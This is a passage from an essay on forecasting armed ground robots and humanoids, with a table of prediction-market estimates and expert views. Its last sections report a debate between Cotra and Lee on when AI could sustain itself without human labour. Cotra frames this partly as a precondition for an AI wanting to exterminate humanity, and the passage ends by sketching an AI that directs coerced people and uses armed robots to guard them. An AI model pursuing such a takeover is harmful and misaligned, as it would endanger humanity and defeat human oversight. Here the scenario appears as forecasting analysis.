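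Kott makes a similar argument about the US Army in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019). He says that disciplined forecasting in the 1990s should have shown that the technology for Future Combat Systems was still decades away.

People who plan their own projects are also prone to what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. Planners imagine the steps to completion and give too little weight to how long similar projects took. In a 1994 experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had given. Even their average worst-case forecast, 49 days, was too short. The students had no commercial reason to be optimistic. Robot makers are in a worse position, because they have to plan work that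 nobody has ever finished.

### What forecasters expect now

Denain and Rivière released their study with a series of questions on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates. Older Metaculus questions also bear on the milestones. They include one from 2025 on when a G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons that need no human approval, and one on Tesla that appears beside *Will China be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024). Manifold's *Humanoid robot kills human in Ukrain war in 2026?* is a play-money betting market. No expert panel seems to forecast armed ground robots in particular.

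| Related milestone | Forecast | Estimate | Date read | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on a larger scale | Russia or Ukraine deploys a million UGVs in one year before 2031 | 25% | 15 October 2026 | 40 |
| 1, on legs | An armed force deploys 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031 | 40% | 15 October 2026 | 62 |
| 3 | A G-20 country fields fully autonomous lethal weapons | April 2031 (middle half: March 2029 to June 2036) | October 2025 | 17 |
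| 4 | A humanoid kills someone in the war in Ukraine during 2026 | 6% | 9 May 2026 | Very few |
| 5, hands only | Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture by themselves | November 2029 | 15 October 2026 | 32 |
| 5, hands only | Robots on sale can build a personal computer by themselves | February 2030 | 15 October 2026 | 23 |
| 5, physical work | General-purpose robots can build a small house by themselves | August 2032 | 15 October 2026 | 16 |
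| 6 | Tesla mass-produces humanoids by the end of 2027 | 8% | September 2025 | 161 |

Metaculus' *Will 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles be deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces* stood at 30% in August, which looks reasonable. At the time, the page listed 15,000 deployments for Ukraine in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. If deployments kept doubling every year, they would reach about 480,000 in 2030. Reaching a million by then would require doubling about every nine and a half months. For quadrupeds, manufacturing capacity is not an obstacle, since 5,000 is about 6% of the number made in 2025. The doubts listed on Metaculus are about usefulness, because robot dogs struggle in mud and reportedly failed to hide from Russian forces in a trial in Ukraine.

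The question about fully autonomous weapons has different criteria from milestone 3. A flying drone would count, and so might a weapon that an army fields but never fires, so the event could happen before any ground robot chooses its own target in a war. But Ukraine is not in the G-20, so if a Ukrainian vehicle became the first ground robot to attack without approval, it would meet milestone 3 and leave the question open.

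The dates for furniture and computers are somewhat doubtful, because AI researchers in 2016 expected robots to assemble any LEGO set by late 2024. Such estimates can also change quickly. The Tesla estimate in Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) fell from 33% in October 2024 to 8% within a year. Over roughly the following ten months, the chance of a general-purpose robot that learns from video and costs under $20,000 before 2030 rose from 48% to 74% in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

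Forecasts of general AI are unstable in the same way. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median date by which experts expect machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also point out that few forecasts about advanced AI have reached their deadlines, so nobody knows whose probabilities to trust. They are wary of treating heavy investment as independent evidence, because the firms that invest the most money often make the boldest claims.

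An anonymous Ukrainian official who develops weapons gives later dates than Foundation does. He expects remote-controlled humanoids on the front line in five years (about 2031) and thinks AI will probably control them in ten (about 2036), according to *AI-chefer slog alarm om menneskeheden*, an article in the Danish newspaper B.T. (Andersen, 2026). He says Ukraine is working towards this, so he has no obvious reason to make it sound far off, and he knows how machines fare at the front. But "on the front line" could mean carrying supplies rather than fighting, and because he is anonymous, he won't be held to account if he is wrong.

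The specialists quoted by The Business Standard are also cautious. Dean Fankhauser, of the robotics advisory firm Robozaps, says it is unrealistic to expect humanoids to play a major combat role in a war over Taiwan today, though he thinks they could advance significantly within a decade. Robert Griffin, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, says robots still find unfamiliar buildings and unexpected events extremely difficult. Neither makes a dated forecast that could later be checked. Both could be right even if a single armed humanoid saw combat in 2028, because one remote-controlled robot in one fight would not be a major role.

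### Cotra and Lee on AI that no longer needs people

Cotra and Lee debate a much harder milestone than any of the six. Cotra calls it self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep growing their own population without human work. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could repair what broke, dig up quartz, and make new chips from it. She proposed the milestone partly because an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity would first need to be able to survive without people.

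Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

They disagree partly about why today's humanoids are not very useful. Cotra blames control, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars, and thinks better AI could make good use of bodies that factories already produce. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. He says dancing looks hard to people but is mostly physics, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. The moderator, Clara Collier, suggests that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as driverless cars use lidar to supplement cameras. Lee also says that engineers can build planes that outperform birds in some respects but nobody can build a bird, and that a hand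 that heals its own cuts may be similarly out of reach for steel and plastic.

Lee gives even more weight to repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge, and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. His best example is Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunch across campus at four miles an hour. He went to see them at George Mason University six years before the debate. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back, but he doesn't know exactly.

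The example is good evidence that a working robot may not spread quickly. But it covers only one company, in a business where people will deliver lunch fairly cheaply. An army losing drivers has a much stronger reason to pay for repairs, and Ukraine's ground robots, which are also mostly wheeled cargo carriers, spread in about three years.

Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids. A robot bolted to the floor can do 95% to 99% of a job, and he thinks people will be needed to do the rest for a long time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over those remaining tasks, much as language models learned many kinds of writing and coding at about the same time.

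Lee and Cotra also disagree about the importance of knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the manuals, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip ordinary robots and design tiny, partly biological machines. Lee doesn't rule that out but thinks it could take decades.

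Cotra and Lee both say what would change their minds. Cotra wants to see charts of how fast robot hands improve and how many humanoids factories make, and she would forecast later dates if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. Shipments are already rising fast, but he means robots that employers can drop into a growing share of jobs, and the sales figures don't show that yet.

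Robots that could run every mine and factory would have most of the physical skills of an infantry soldier. Cotra's forecast therefore implies at least roughly even odds of robots with those skills within ten years, unless AI takes the biological route. Lee's forecast doesn't imply that combat robots are far off. He could see an armed humanoid in combat next year, and even a robot that clears buildings in the 2030s, and still expect self-sufficient AI to take 50 years.

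His point about repair also matters less for small numbers of military robots. He accepts that an AI needing only a thousand humanoids could keep replacing robots that broke every week. An army could do the same for an assault unit, but hundreds of thousands of robots would need an enormous repair industry, so his objection applies most strongly to milestone 6.

Cotra and Lee agree that a weaker form of self-sufficiency, in which an AI directs people through cameras and earpieces, would come first. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but that it would take far more than thousands of people, probably tens of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed today and wants someone to track the number. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, an AI could rely on a few people who were coerced or willing. Armed robots could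 then matter long before factories make them by the hundred thousand, because a small force might be enough to guard the people the AI still needed.
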